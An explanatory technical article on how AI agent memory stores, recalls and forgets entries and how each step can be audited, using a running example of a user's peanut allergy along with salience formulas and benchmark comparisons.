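# Inspectable and Opaque Memory in AI Agents: How Recall and Forgetting Can Be Audited

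## What agent memory does and what there is to inspect

Agent memory is information that an AI agent keeps outside the current conversation and can use in later ones. An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model work on tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a file system. The memory is usually a folder of text files or rows in a database. Each separately stored item is called an entry, and whatever holds the entries is called the memory store. A mix of ordinary code and the model's own choices determines which entries are added, which are retrieved for the model to read, and which are removed.

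An agent's memory is inspectable if its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, can read and recompute its decisions about selection and forgetting. It is opaque to an examiner who cannot read or recompute them. Few systems are wholly one or the other, and the same system can be inspectable to one person and opaque to another.

### Why the model needs a store at all

A language model holds information in its weights, which are the numbers that training fixed, and in its context window, which is the text it reads before producing its next output. Neither carries information from one conversation to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as stateless, with frozen knowledge in the weights. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result, in which an agent receives a task, calls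 its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it learned along the way.

Further training could put new facts into the weights. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, explains why most deployed agents avoid this. Every new fact needs another round of training, nobody can locate a particular fact, such as a user's birthday, in the weights, and methods for removing a fact from trained weights are immature. These problems make the approach nearly unusable for anyone who has to audit a memory or honour a deletion request.

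Giving the model the entire history every time is an underrated approach. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) generated chats and emails for fictional users and compared several memory designs with reading everything. With three weeks of history, reading everything tied or beat the memory systems. With nine weeks, neither approach was clearly more accurate, though the best memory system needed only about half as much reading per question. The full history is also a memory store, because it must be saved between sessions and loaded again, and its rule is simply to recall everything.

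### Writing, managing and recalling

Du writes the working of a memory as a loop of two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (say, a user's message), $M_t$ is the store, $g_t$ is the agent's current goals, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its instructions, which produces the action $a_t$. The function $R$ performs recall by selecting entries and placing them in the text the model reads. The function $U$ then updates the store, using feedback from the environment, $o_t$, and any reward signal, $r_t$. It covers both writing and managing, so it adds, summarises and removes entries, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. This distinction between store and recall matters to an auditor because the model reads only $R(M_t, x_t)$, so an entry can sit in $M_t$ for a year without reaching the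 model.

A small invented example makes this concrete. An assistant has a user named Ruth, and by May its store holds these entries, each with its provenance (the record of where it came from):

- Allergy: "Ruth is allergic to peanuts." Ruth mentioned it on 3 March while asking for a lunch recipe.
- Trip: "Ruth is going to Lisbon in June and wants to eat well there." Ruth said so on 14 April.
- Style: "Ruth prefers short replies in plain paragraphs." The assistant inferred this on 2 May from her edits to its drafts.

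The allergy entry might never have existed. Anthropic explains in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that its assistant Claude does not store health topics by default. A user who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy has to turn on a setting, and Claude does not go back to save earlier mentions. A missing entry may therefore result from this policy, or it may be a failure. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests from August 2024, the assistant Coze often failed to record facts that users revealed indirectly, while ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chat went on.

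Now suppose that in September Ruth asks for a dinner menu for six. Many systems recall by similarity search. A separate model has turned each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system embeds the request $q$ in the same way and compares it with each entry $e$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert}$$

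A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are largely unrelated. The system sorts the entries by this score and gives the model the $k$ highest, which is called top-k recall. Suppose the trip scores 0.46 because it mentions eating, the allergy 0.41 and the style preference 0.09. With $k = 2$, the model receives the trip and the allergy, so the menu avoids peanuts but may run to two pages because the style preference is missing. If $k = 1$, the model receives only the Lisbon trip and may well suggest satay, which is often served with peanut sauce.

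This can happen even when retrieval works correctly, because similarity measures how closely a text resembles the request, and the style preference affects nearly every reply but resembles almost no request. Designers therefore use a salience score, a number that ranks entries by how much they deserve to be kept or recalled, often based on recency, relevance and importance. A designer could give the allergy a high importance so that the agent recalls it whenever food comes up, or always.

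Between conversations, a background process called consolidation may merge, rewrite or promote entries, where promotion means moving an entry from short-term to lasting memory. In July it might change Ruth's trip entry to "Ruth went to Lisbon in June." Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a nearly identical example from OpenAI, in which ChatGPT's memory changes an entry about going to Singapore to say that the user has gone. Consolidation could also combine two entries into "Ruth enjoys food and travel and is careful about nuts." This is a derived record, meaning an entry made from earlier ones, and it makes a medical fact look like a preference.

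Demotion lowers an entry's rank or tier so that recall picks it less often, but the entry still exists. The Lisbon trip is a likely candidate by autumn. Eviction is automatic removal, usually because the store is full. A rule that evicts the least recently used entry might remove the one about Ruth's allergy if she has asked only about spreadsheets since March. Deletion is removal that a person requests or a rule requires. If Ruth asks the assistant to forget Lisbon, the trip entry is deleted, but the derived record about food and travel may remain.

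These failures all look the same to Ruth. If the September menu contains peanuts, the assistant may never have written the entry, consolidation may have made it too vague, eviction may have removed it, it may have ranked just below the cut-off, or the model may have read it but not used it. Du notes that such failures tend to be silent, because a memory system that pages out the wrong record raises no error and the only symptom is a somewhat worse answer.

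### What a memory benchmark asks

Benchmarks are the usual way to compare memory systems. In LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, a system receives dated chat sessions one at a time and then answers a question, and a language model grades the answer. The 500 questions test whether the system can find a stated detail, combine information from several sessions, recognize that a fact has changed, reason about dates, and decline to answer when the history does not contain the answer. Histories run to about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in one version and 1.5 million in another. A typical item based on Ruth's case would place the peanut remark in a session about lunch, among dozens of unrelated sessions, and then ask what she cannot eat. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents the LoCoMo benchmark, which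 uses conversations between two simulated characters, averaging 300 turns over up to 35 sessions. It asks for summaries of events and further dialogue as well as answers. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for agents that work on websites. The memory system takes in records of past work and returns evidence for each question. The same model then answers from that evidence for every system, so differences in answering skill don't affect the comparison. The best design reached 72.5%.

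Such scores measure whether, on average, memory returns the right fact at the right time for invented users. *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes that every LongMemEval target is something literally said in the conversation. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) separates answering from acting, and its benchmark checks whether an agent acts on the latest stored value. An assistant could correctly state Ruth's new travel date and still book the hotel for the old one. Conversely, agents in the *MemAudit* (2026) experiments completed nearly all their tasks, yet only a moderate share of the facts about the user could be reconstructed from the full store, and substantially fewer from top-k recall. The ranking of designs can also depend on the length of the test. Spencer found that the memory design that led at three weeks fell from 96% to 72% on early facts by week nine, because it had evicted them. A high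 score is a reason to consider a design, but it doesn't show what happened to one user's allergy entry in September.

### Four things that can be open or closed

For that question there are four separate things to inspect:

1. The contents of the store at a given moment.
2. The rule that selects and drops entries.
3. The history of what the rule did: each write, merge, demotion and removal, plus a recall log of which entries the system considered for a request, how they scored and which ones it gave to the model.
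4. The influence of an entry, meaning the difference it makes to what the agent does, compared with the same situation without it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes a similar division, arguing that a memory's origin, updates, retrievals and downstream influence should all remain inspectable. These are worth separating because being able to inspect one helps surprisingly little with inspecting the next.

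Suppose Ruth can open a settings page and read every entry in the agent's memory, including one about the allergy. Seeing it reassures her, but she cannot tell whether the agent would retrieve it when asked for a dinner menu, because she cannot see the rule that selects entries.

Suppose instead that the rule is public: top-2 by cosine similarity, with the code available. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes a real system of this open kind, in which recall is an explicit database query that anyone with access can run again. Ruth complains in December about the September menu, and the operator reruns the recall. The store has changed since then, so the rerun shows what the rule would select in December. Recomputing the September decision takes the September contents, which means somebody had to keep a history. (MOSS also logs every call as it happens, and keeps its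 records as timestamped text.)

A log can record every change to an agent's memory without revealing the rule behind those changes. If a language model decides what to drop, the log may show when the allergy entry was removed (9 July) and which process removed it, but it will not contain a formula for predicting the next removal. The model can be asked for a reason, but its answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the decision was made.

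Influence differs from the other things to inspect because no file records it. Suppose the recall log shows that the model received the allergy entry at 18:04, and the menu contains no peanuts. The model might have proposed mushroom risotto anyway. To find out, a tester has to run the same request several times with the entry and several times without it. Even without access to the memory store or logs, a tester can open two fresh accounts, mention the allergy in one of them, and compare the menus. This shows the effect of having told the assistant, but not which entry carried the information or whether a summary did.

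### Who is looking

How much of this is visible depends on the examiner. Besides the user and the operator there is the vendor, the company that makes the model or hosts the memory service, and the outside researcher, who has no privileged access. In a consumer assistant the vendor and the operator are usually the same company. The normal situation is roughly this:

| Examiner | Contents | Rule | History | Influence |
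|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the settings page shows, sometimes only a summary | Rarely | Little, occasionally past versions | Can compare replies with memory on and off |
| Operator | Everything in a store it runs itself | Its own code, but not choices the model makes | Whatever it logged | Can rerun a request without the entry |
| Vendor | Everything in stores it hosts | Its own code, but a learned rule may resist explanation | Whatever it logged and still retains | Can rerun a request without the entry |
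| Outside researcher | What a test account shows | Only published code or documents | Rarely | Can compare test accounts |

Users see the least of a memory system's past. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) observe in *Where the Evidence Lives* that when a product shows users its memory store at all, they see only its contents at one moment, not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. Even the contents shown may be incomplete, since OpenAI states on its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that the memory summary may not include every detail ChatGPT can draw on.

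What an operator can inspect depends on where the memory is stored. With the developer feature that Anthropic documents in *Memory tool*, Claude only requests file operations, and the operator's application carries them out on storage the operator controls. If Ruth's assistant were built this way, its operator could record every file Claude opened before writing the September menu. The operator could inspect the memory's contents and history, but mostly not the rule for recall, because the choice of which file to open happens inside the model. An operator who uses storage on Anthropic's platform depends more on what Anthropic exposes, which is a good deal. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that traces a memory to the agent and session it came from. According to the reference page *Versions de mémoire*, every change to a memory adds a version that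 records who made the change, and that version remains for a retention period after the memory itself is deleted.

Vendors can in principle see the most, but only while they keep the records. OpenAI says it may retain logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so an inquiry that begins in December may find no log of a memory deleted in September.

Outside researchers usually have only the access a customer has. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) compares nine memory designs but leaves ChatGPT's and Coze's indexing and retrieval methods blank because they were unknown. Both products offered memory only through their web interfaces, so human annotators typed in the conversations by hand, and the test was reduced to 97 questions with histories of three to six sessions. The benchmark can also score retrieval directly, but only for a system that exposes what it retrieved. A researcher who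 installs a copy of open-source software becomes its operator and can inspect everything except what happened in other people's installations.

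## Choosing a form of memory: text files, databases, learned policies and hidden states

The form of an agent's memory largely determines what anyone can later inspect. Du sorts designs by whether a fixed rule, a prompted language model or a learned policy controls what is stored, retrieved and discarded. For an auditor, that difference matters more than whether the text is in a file or a database. The table ranks the common forms roughly by how readable they are to an operator who runs the system and logs what it does.

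| Form | Contents | Rule | History | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text file the agent edits | Readable | Inside the model | Complete if every version survives | Rerun without the line |
| Database with a fixed scoring rule | Readable | Readable for ranking, rarely for writing | Complete if the log keeps scores | Rerun without the entry |
| Store a prompted model manages | Readable | Only the prompt | Operations, without reliable reasons | Rerun without the entry |
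| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | Readable | Only the reward and the weights | Operations, without reliable reasons | Rerun without the entry |
| Latent vectors or changed weights | Numbers | Often a published formula | Snapshots of numbers | Replay without the original message |

### Text files

In the simplest design, the whole memory is one file. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up information in digital building models, includes a memory of this kind. After each session, a memory-writing agent decides whether to change a compact file named memory.md, and at the next task the system puts that file into the model's instructions. Writing to memory means editing the file, recall means reading all of it, and forgetting happens when an edit overwrites or deletes a line. The open-source agent OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents also keep memory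 in files. If Ruth's peanut allergy was in a file that the system loaded in full in September, an auditor can rule out that recall missed it.

A file that outgrows the context window needs a search. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a system called GrepMem for this, which works as follows:

1. The software around the model appends every message, tool call and tool result to a plain-text log that nothing edits afterwards.
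2. When the context nears its limit, the model writes a summary and continues from the task and that summary.
3. From then on the model can search the log with a text pattern, such as "allerg" or "peanut", and receives the matching lines in time order with some surrounding text.

The agent loses text only from its context, because the log keeps every word. The log also records the searches and their results, so the operator gets a recall log without extra work. However, a search can miss a relevant entry that uses different words. If Ruth had written that satay makes her throat swell, neither search pattern would have found it.

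Being able to read a memory file doesn't show how the model decides what to write in it, though. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested memories on facts that depend on one another, such as a user's rule to switch to a certain drug if a diagnosis changes. One of the systems tested was a single markdown file that a model reads and edits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the editor, it correctly answered 5% of the questions about such knock-on changes. With Claude Opus 4.7 it did much better, because that model worked out the consequence when the new diagnosis arrived and wrote the new drug into the file. This cost about 70 times as much as the baseline. The file format and tools were the same both times, so an auditor could not have predicted the difference from the empty file or its editing commands. Keeping every version of the file doesn't solve this, because running the same session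 again may produce a different edit.

### Database entries with a fixed rule

A fixed rule moves part of the decision out of the model and into code. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a deliberately minimal example named BRIDGE. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual term for fetching stored text and giving it to a model.) To write, BRIDGE cuts conversations into blocks of up to 2,000 tokens, has a language model write a note on each, and stores the note, the original text and an embedding. To recall, it ranks the blocks $B$ once by cosine similarity and once by BM25, a keyword score that gives rare words more weight, and then combines the two ranks:

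$$s(B) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\cos}(B)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(B)}$$

Suppose Ruth asks for a dinner menu with "nothing anyone is allergic to". The Lisbon trip comes first by similarity and third by keywords, so it scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. The allergy comes second by similarity and first by keywords, so it scores 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 and ranks above the trip. Anyone with the ranks can check this by hand. BRIDGE then gives the model the ten best blocks in date order, three of them in the original wording. Liu and colleagues found that dropping the date order lowered the score by 7.7 points on questions about facts that had changed.

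BRIDGE does not forget entries. A rule for forgetting requires more information about each entry, which *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) provides by sorting facts into eleven categories. Facts about identity lose half their weight in 19 days, and facts about travel logistics in four. A newer fact about the same attribute can replace an older one, and deadlines expire. Each of these effects is a separate term in the final score, so the operator can see why an entry ranked where it did.

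In both systems, however, the early steps still depend on a language model. It writes BRIDGE's notes, and in Fortunate Recall it assigns the categories and shortlists 20 candidates before the formula ranks them. An operator can recompute the score from the categories, but not the categories themselves. Spencer saw one system file a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user caught a cold, the cold replaced the allergy because of the wrong category, even though the replacement rule worked exactly as written.

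Graph databases store relations, such as "Ruth – allergic to – peanuts", and recall by following them. Here too, the extraction step can make mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a graph can return a mechanically valid path over wrongly extracted relations, and recommends adding a graph only after measuring failures that simpler search can't fix. Search can also miss correct relations. In one case that Jung and colleagues traced, the graph system Graphiti had stored a rule, an old value and the event that changed the value, but its search returned only the rule and the old value.

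### Stores that a prompted model manages

The memory system Mem0 uses a language model to decide how to update its memory. According to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), it retrieves the stored entries most similar to a new piece of information and prompts the model to choose ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (do nothing). Other designs let the model rewrite the memory freely instead of choosing from fixed operations. MemGPT, an early system modelled on how an operating system manages a computer's memory, gives the model tools for appending to its core memory and searching an archive, and the model decides when to use them. Recall is often an ordinary similarity search, so the model's judgement matters most in forgetting.

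That judgement can fail even in simple cases. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later says, "I adopted another dog named Scout". An untrained model treated this as a contradiction, deleted the memory of Buddy and added one of Scout.

Repeated rewriting does slower damage, which Du calls summarization drift. In Du's example, a day-one instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but tends to vanish by the third. The operator can log the prompt, the available entries and the operation the model chose. With those logs, the operator can find Buddy's disappearance in a minute, but can't identify which other users' dogs are at risk of being forgotten.

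### Managers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from prompted memory managers, through partly trained ones, to systems that learn the whole process. In Memory-R1, the clearest example, the manager receives new information and the related entries, picks one of Mem0's four operations, and writes any new text. A second model then tries to answer a question using the updated store. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

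One of the two training methods that Yan and colleagues used, GRPO, compares several attempts $i$ at the same decision by how far each reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

When Scout arrives and the later question is "How many dogs?", adding an entry for Scout and merging it with Buddy's both lead to "2 dogs" and earn 1. Deleting Buddy and doing nothing both lead to a wrong answer and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good choices get +1 and the bad ones −1, and training makes the manager more likely to make the good choices. The reward doesn't distinguish adding from merging or record a reason for either. It also gives no credit for keeping a fact that no training question needs, which is worrying when the fact is an allergy.

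Memory-R1, trained on 152 questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the model, scored 62.7 on LoCoMo under a language-model judge, against 45.7 for Mem0. A version that only imitated examples from GPT-5 scored 58.8, so reinforcement learning accounts for perhaps four points of the 17-point lead over Mem0. Yan and colleagues also trained the model that answers the questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead came from the memory manager.

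Later systems give the trained model more to do. *Mem-α* (2025) trains a model to build a whole memory with core, semantic and episodic parts, all stored as text. A write may not become useful until hundreds of steps later, so *Mem-T* (2026) works back from a successful answer and rewards the writes that produced the entries it used.

So the entries remain readable, but the rule is in the manager's weights. An operator who keeps those weights can rerun the manager on the same input, which a vendor's changing model usually doesn't allow, but each rerun predicts only one case. Alternatively, the operator can study the manager's behavior statistically, as *MemHarness* (2026) does for a trained agent that can accept a memory unchanged, adapt it or reject it. In household tasks, the agent rejected 0.6% of memories that fitted the situation. After a minimal factual edit broke the fit, it rejected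 6.4% and still accepted 37.3% unchanged. Such rates are enough to compare the tendencies of two versions of a manager.

### Latent vectors and changed weights

Memory can also consist of numbers that can't be read as text. A model computes vectors for each token it reads, and a system can save some of these vectors, load them again later, and forget them by discarding them. MemGen, a design from 2025, trains one component to decide when the agent needs a memory and another to generate a short sequence of vectors, which enter the model's reasoning in place of words.

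Other designs change weights. The plainest method fine-tunes an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the agent's history. Titans, an architecture from Google researchers, updates a small memory network while the model is reading. Leaving out a momentum term, its rule is roughly

$$W_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\,W_t - \eta_t \nabla_W\, \ell(W_t; x_t)$$

where $W_t$ is the network's weights and $\ell$ measures how badly the network reproduces what the new input $x_t$ contains. A surprising input gives a large gradient and so a large write. The factor $1 - \alpha_t$ shrinks everything already there, which is the forgetting. Recall means running the network on a query and passing the output on to the rest of the model.

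This is almost the reverse of a text file. The update rule is an equation that anyone with the weights and inputs can recompute exactly, but a person can't understand the contents by reading them. An operator who saves $W$ after every session has a complete record of its values. To learn what Ruth's remark about peanuts contributed, though, the operator would have to restore the snapshot from before the remark and replay everything since with the remark left out.

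Such memories do poorly on facts but sometimes do well on skills. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, compared eleven forms of memory under the same conditions. With the model Qwen3-32B, the adapter scored 0.40 on LoCoMo and 0.17 on questions about conflicting facts, while plain vector search scored 0.58 and 0.30. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the same adapter raised the success rate from 22.4% without memory to 29.9% and added only about 5% to the running time.

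### What readability costs

Keeping memory readable seems to hurt factual recall very little, and readable memory often performs better than the alternatives. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) tested eleven memory systems on three benchmarks, with three models each, against a baseline of plain retrieval from the raw history with two rounds of search. Nine of the 99 scores beat the baseline, none of them on LongMemEval.

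Much of the damage happens when a system writes facts to memory. When He and colleagues traced individual facts into the stores, they found that Memory-R2, a trained memory manager, had kept 72.6% of them intact. MemoryOS had kept 98.4% but still scored 7.6 to 10 points below plain retrieval on LongMemEval. They also found that processing can scatter or rephrase evidence so that search no longer finds it. The best result for a trained system was Mem-T's 38.4% against 34.5% on MINT-Eval, which tests recall of facts when many similar updates interfere with them.

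The MEME benchmark by Jung and colleagues gives prices as well. Every system in this table used GPT-4.1-mini, and costs are per test episode of about 35,000 tokens:

| Memory | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One markdown file, edited by the model | 0.42 | $0.05 |
| Whole conversation, no memory | 0.41 | $0.16 |
| Vector search over raw text | 0.33 | $0.03 |
| Mem0 | 0.28 | $0.11 |
| Wiki that a model compiles from daily logs | 0.10 | $1.39 |
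| Graphiti (graph) | 0.03 | $0.55 |

The graph's result probably depends heavily on this one implementation and a small model. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a different graph design scored highest on LoCoMo, at 0.68, though it took 29 seconds per question against 2.6 for vector search. The ranking also changed with the task. On ALFWorld, a store of short strategies that a model distils from past attempts did best, with 32.1% success. Keyword search over raw records reached 21.6%, slightly worse than no memory.

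Text search does surprisingly well against embedding-based vector search, but it uses many tokens. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC compared the two on 116 LongMemEval questions, using ten combinations of agent software and model. When results went straight into the context, text search won with all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When the agent had to open a file to see the results, vector search won with five. In *LMEB* (2026), letting an agent search this way took about 80,000 tokens for a simple question and 209,000 for one that combines several facts. Yang and colleagues report that GrepMem was 95–97% accurate at looking up exact records in long streams, while summarizing or hiding old text reached at most 21%. But exact records suit text search especially well, and the test covered only one nine-billion-parameter model, within single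 long runs rather than over months with a user.

Two cautions apply to all these numbers. First, *MemDelta* (2026) describes a memory system whose apparent 11-point gain did not come from its architecture, and recommends changing one component at a time. Second, most of the tests consist of questions about the past. When Liu and colleagues instead gave agents ordinary tasks to which an earlier rule applied, LangMem, which stores separate facts, was better at following rules, while BRIDGE was better at continuing patterns that the user had only demonstrated. BRIDGE retrieved the relevant rule in all 20 cases they checked, but the model often ignored it.

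### How the ranking changes with length of use

Most benchmarks test one length of history, but *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, July 2026) tests several. It also creates the answer key before the conversations, whereas researchers usually extract the key from finished conversations and introduce errors. A program first generates a list of facts about a fictional user's life, each with the dates between which it is true. A language model then writes chats and emails around these facts, a checker confirms that every planted fact appears in the text, and templates turn the list into questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answers the questions for every memory design, and Claude Sonnet 5 grades the answers three times.

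Spencer compared five designs:

- The curated map is a markdown page of limited size that a model maintains, evicting entries when it fills up.
- The vector store keeps everything and recalls by similarity.
- The graph keeps everything as typed relations with their sources, so that a claim in someone else's email stays marked as a claim.
- The first hybrid uses ordinary code to turn the graph into a map.
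- The layered design keeps the graph and dated records of events, has a model compile them into a short wiki, and adds a fresh graph search for each question.

A short test with 14 users and 275 questions put the layered design first with 96.8%, then the map (94.2%), the graph (93.2%), the vector store (91.0%) and the first hybrid (89.5%). The long test followed six other users for nine weeks and asked 108 questions at each of three points. These are the percentages correct:

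| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Vector store | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Layered | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Reading everything | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| No memory | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

The map led the graph by 17 answers out of 324 in week three and by two in week six, but trailed by 39 in week nine, so the graph overtook it at or soon after six weeks. Eviction explains the map's losses, since the graph answered every question about the earliest facts in week nine. The vector store evicted nothing but did just as badly on those facts, falling from 88.9% to 70.4%, because newer entries on similar subjects pushed the old ones down the ranking. An auditor can tell these two failures apart by checking whether the entry still exists. Eviction also kept the map's token use steady at about 1,180 per question,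 while the number of tokens read grew by roughly half for the graph and the layered design.

Six users is a small sample. The swing towards the graph averaged 17.3 points and appeared in five of the six (exact test, p = 0.063). A second judge, from another model family, found it in all six (p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six users). That judge also placed reading everything ahead of the layered design in week nine, so it is unclear which ranks first. The users are invented and tidier than real ones, a single model answered all the questions, and the designs differ in several ways at once. Spencer also distributes the layered design as an open-source library, Veracium, and developed it after seeing results from the short test, though the six long-test users came later. The comparison includes no trained manager and no memory in weights. A larger page or a quieter user would presumably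 move the crossover from six weeks.

### What speaks for each form

A text file suits a small set of entries that would cause serious problems if missed, such as allergies and standing instructions. The model reads the whole file, and the operator can save every version. When the memory is too large to read in full, a database with a fixed rule is the best choice for anyone who expects to be asked why an entry was or wasn't retrieved, as long as the log records the scores and the labels they were based on.

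A model prompted to manage memory is useful where facts contradict each other in ways that designers can't list in advance. It's much safer if each update marks the old entry as replaced but keeps it, so that someone can restore it. Training a model to manage memory makes sense for a narrow job with plenty of questions that software can grade, though the operator should expect to examine it by testing. Weights and latent vectors are worth considering for skills, but they are a poor place for personal facts that a user may ask to see, correct or remove.

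The case for keeping the raw history is strong, whatever form the memory takes. When He and colleagues searched the original text alongside each of three existing memory systems, scores on LongMemEval rose from 73.6% to 82.8% for SimpleMem, from 75.0% to 80.0% for Mem-T and from 73.4% to 76.4% for MemoryOS. The history also lets an auditor compare what Ruth wrote in March with what the memory stored. But honoring a request to forget Lisbon then means deleting it from the history too.

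## Setting a salience score that others can recompute

Anyone with the same formula and the same inputs should be able to recompute a salience score and get the same ranking. The formula is usually easy to obtain, but the inputs are harder because they change with every conversation, some come from a language model, and an entry's score often depends on what else was in the store.

### The Generative Agents score

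Many designs descend from a single formula. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, used a language model to control the characters of a simulated town. Each character collected far more memories than the model could read, so the system ranked them by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{2} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{3} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

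- Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of hours, in the town's time, since the system last recalled the entry.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. When the system creates an entry, it asks the model to rate how poignant the memory is, giving brushing teeth as an example of 1 and a break-up as an example of 10.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry's embedding and the embedding of the current situation.

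These components have different ranges, so the system rescales each one across all the entries $j$ before adding them:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \min_j x_j}{\max_j x_j - \min_j x_j}$$

The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 (min-max scaling). Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1 and gave the model as many of the top entries as would fit in its context window. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

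The decay factor halves an entry's recency about every six days. That is reasonable for daily life in a simulated town, but an assistant may serve the same person for years. After a month without recall, recency falls to 0.027, so it hardly distinguishes an entry last used in August from one last used in February.

### Ruth's three entries

Suppose Ruth asks for her dinner menu on 12 September, and the system counts real hours. It last recalled the allergy 60 days ago, so the raw recency is $0.995^{1440}$, or about 0.0007. It recalled the style preference yesterday, which gives $0.995^{24}$, or 0.887. The trip came up ten days ago. Relevance is the same as before, and the model has rated the allergy 9, the trip 4 and the style preference 3. Each cell shows the raw value and then the scaled one:

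| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.0007 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.41 → 0.865 | 1.865 |
| Trip | 0.300 → 0.338 | 4 → 0.167 | 0.46 → 1 | 1.505 |
| Style | 0.887 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 0.09 → 0 | 1.000 |

Importance rescues the allergy here. It has the worst possible recency and still comes first. But nothing guarantees a rating of 9, since the prompt asks about poignancy and a remark about peanuts in a lunch recipe is not very poignant. These are the totals for lower ratings, with everything else unchanged and the system recalling the top two:

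| Allergy's rating | Allergy | Trip | Style | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.865 | 1.505 | 1.000 | Allergy, trip |
| 5 | 1.865 | 1.838 | 1.000 | Allergy, trip |
| 4 | 1.865 | 2.338 | 1.000 | Trip, allergy |
| 3 | 0.865 | 2.338 | 1.000 | Trip, style |

When the allergy's rating falls from 4 to 3, its total falls by a full point and it drops out. This happens because the scaling stretches whatever ratings are present to fill the range from 0 to 1. At 4 the allergy is tied for the highest rating in the store, and at 3 it is tied for the lowest. The trip's total also changes from row to row, although nothing about the trip has changed.

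A new entry can do the same damage. In the row where the allergy is rated 5, it ranks first. Ruth then mentions that she and her partner separated in August, and the model rates this 10. The separation's relevance to a dinner menu is 0.12, and the system last recalled it ten days ago. The importance scale now runs from 3 to 10, so the allergy's scaled importance falls from 1 to 0.286 and its total falls to 1.151. The trip scores 1.481 and the separation 1.419, so the model reads those two entries and plans a dinner without taking the peanut allergy into account. An auditor who compared the allergy entry before and after would find no change.

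The weights also affect the ranking. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, adapted this score with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. With those weights and only the original three entries, the allergy ranks second even with a rating of 3. It scores 2.59, while the style preference scores 0.5.

A designer can avoid the dependence on other entries by skipping the scaling. The retriever in LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* adds similarity to $(1 - \text{decay rate})^{h}$, so an entry's score stays the same whatever else is in the store. Adding a tenth of the importance rating to that sum would remove the abrupt change between 3 and 4, but the allergy would then need a rating of at least 8 to reach the top two. The cosines in this example differ by at most 0.37 while the recency values differ by 0.89,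 so recency has most of the influence on the ranking. Without scaling, the designer has to choose weights that account for the actual spread of each component.

### Forgetting curves and activation

Psychology offers other ways to treat time. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed the forgetting curve of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

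$R$ is the fraction of the memory that remains, $t$ is the time since the user first mentioned the fact or the system last recalled it, and $S$ is the strength of the memory. $S$ starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0, so a memory that is recalled often fades more slowly. Zhong and colleagues call this an exploratory and highly simplified model.

The formula handles Ruth's allergy badly because it depends only on use, not on how serious a fact is. If the system has recalled the allergy once since March, then $S = 2$, and after 60 days $R$ is $e^{-30}$, which is practically zero. The entry would need 86 recalls to keep half its strength over 60 idle days.

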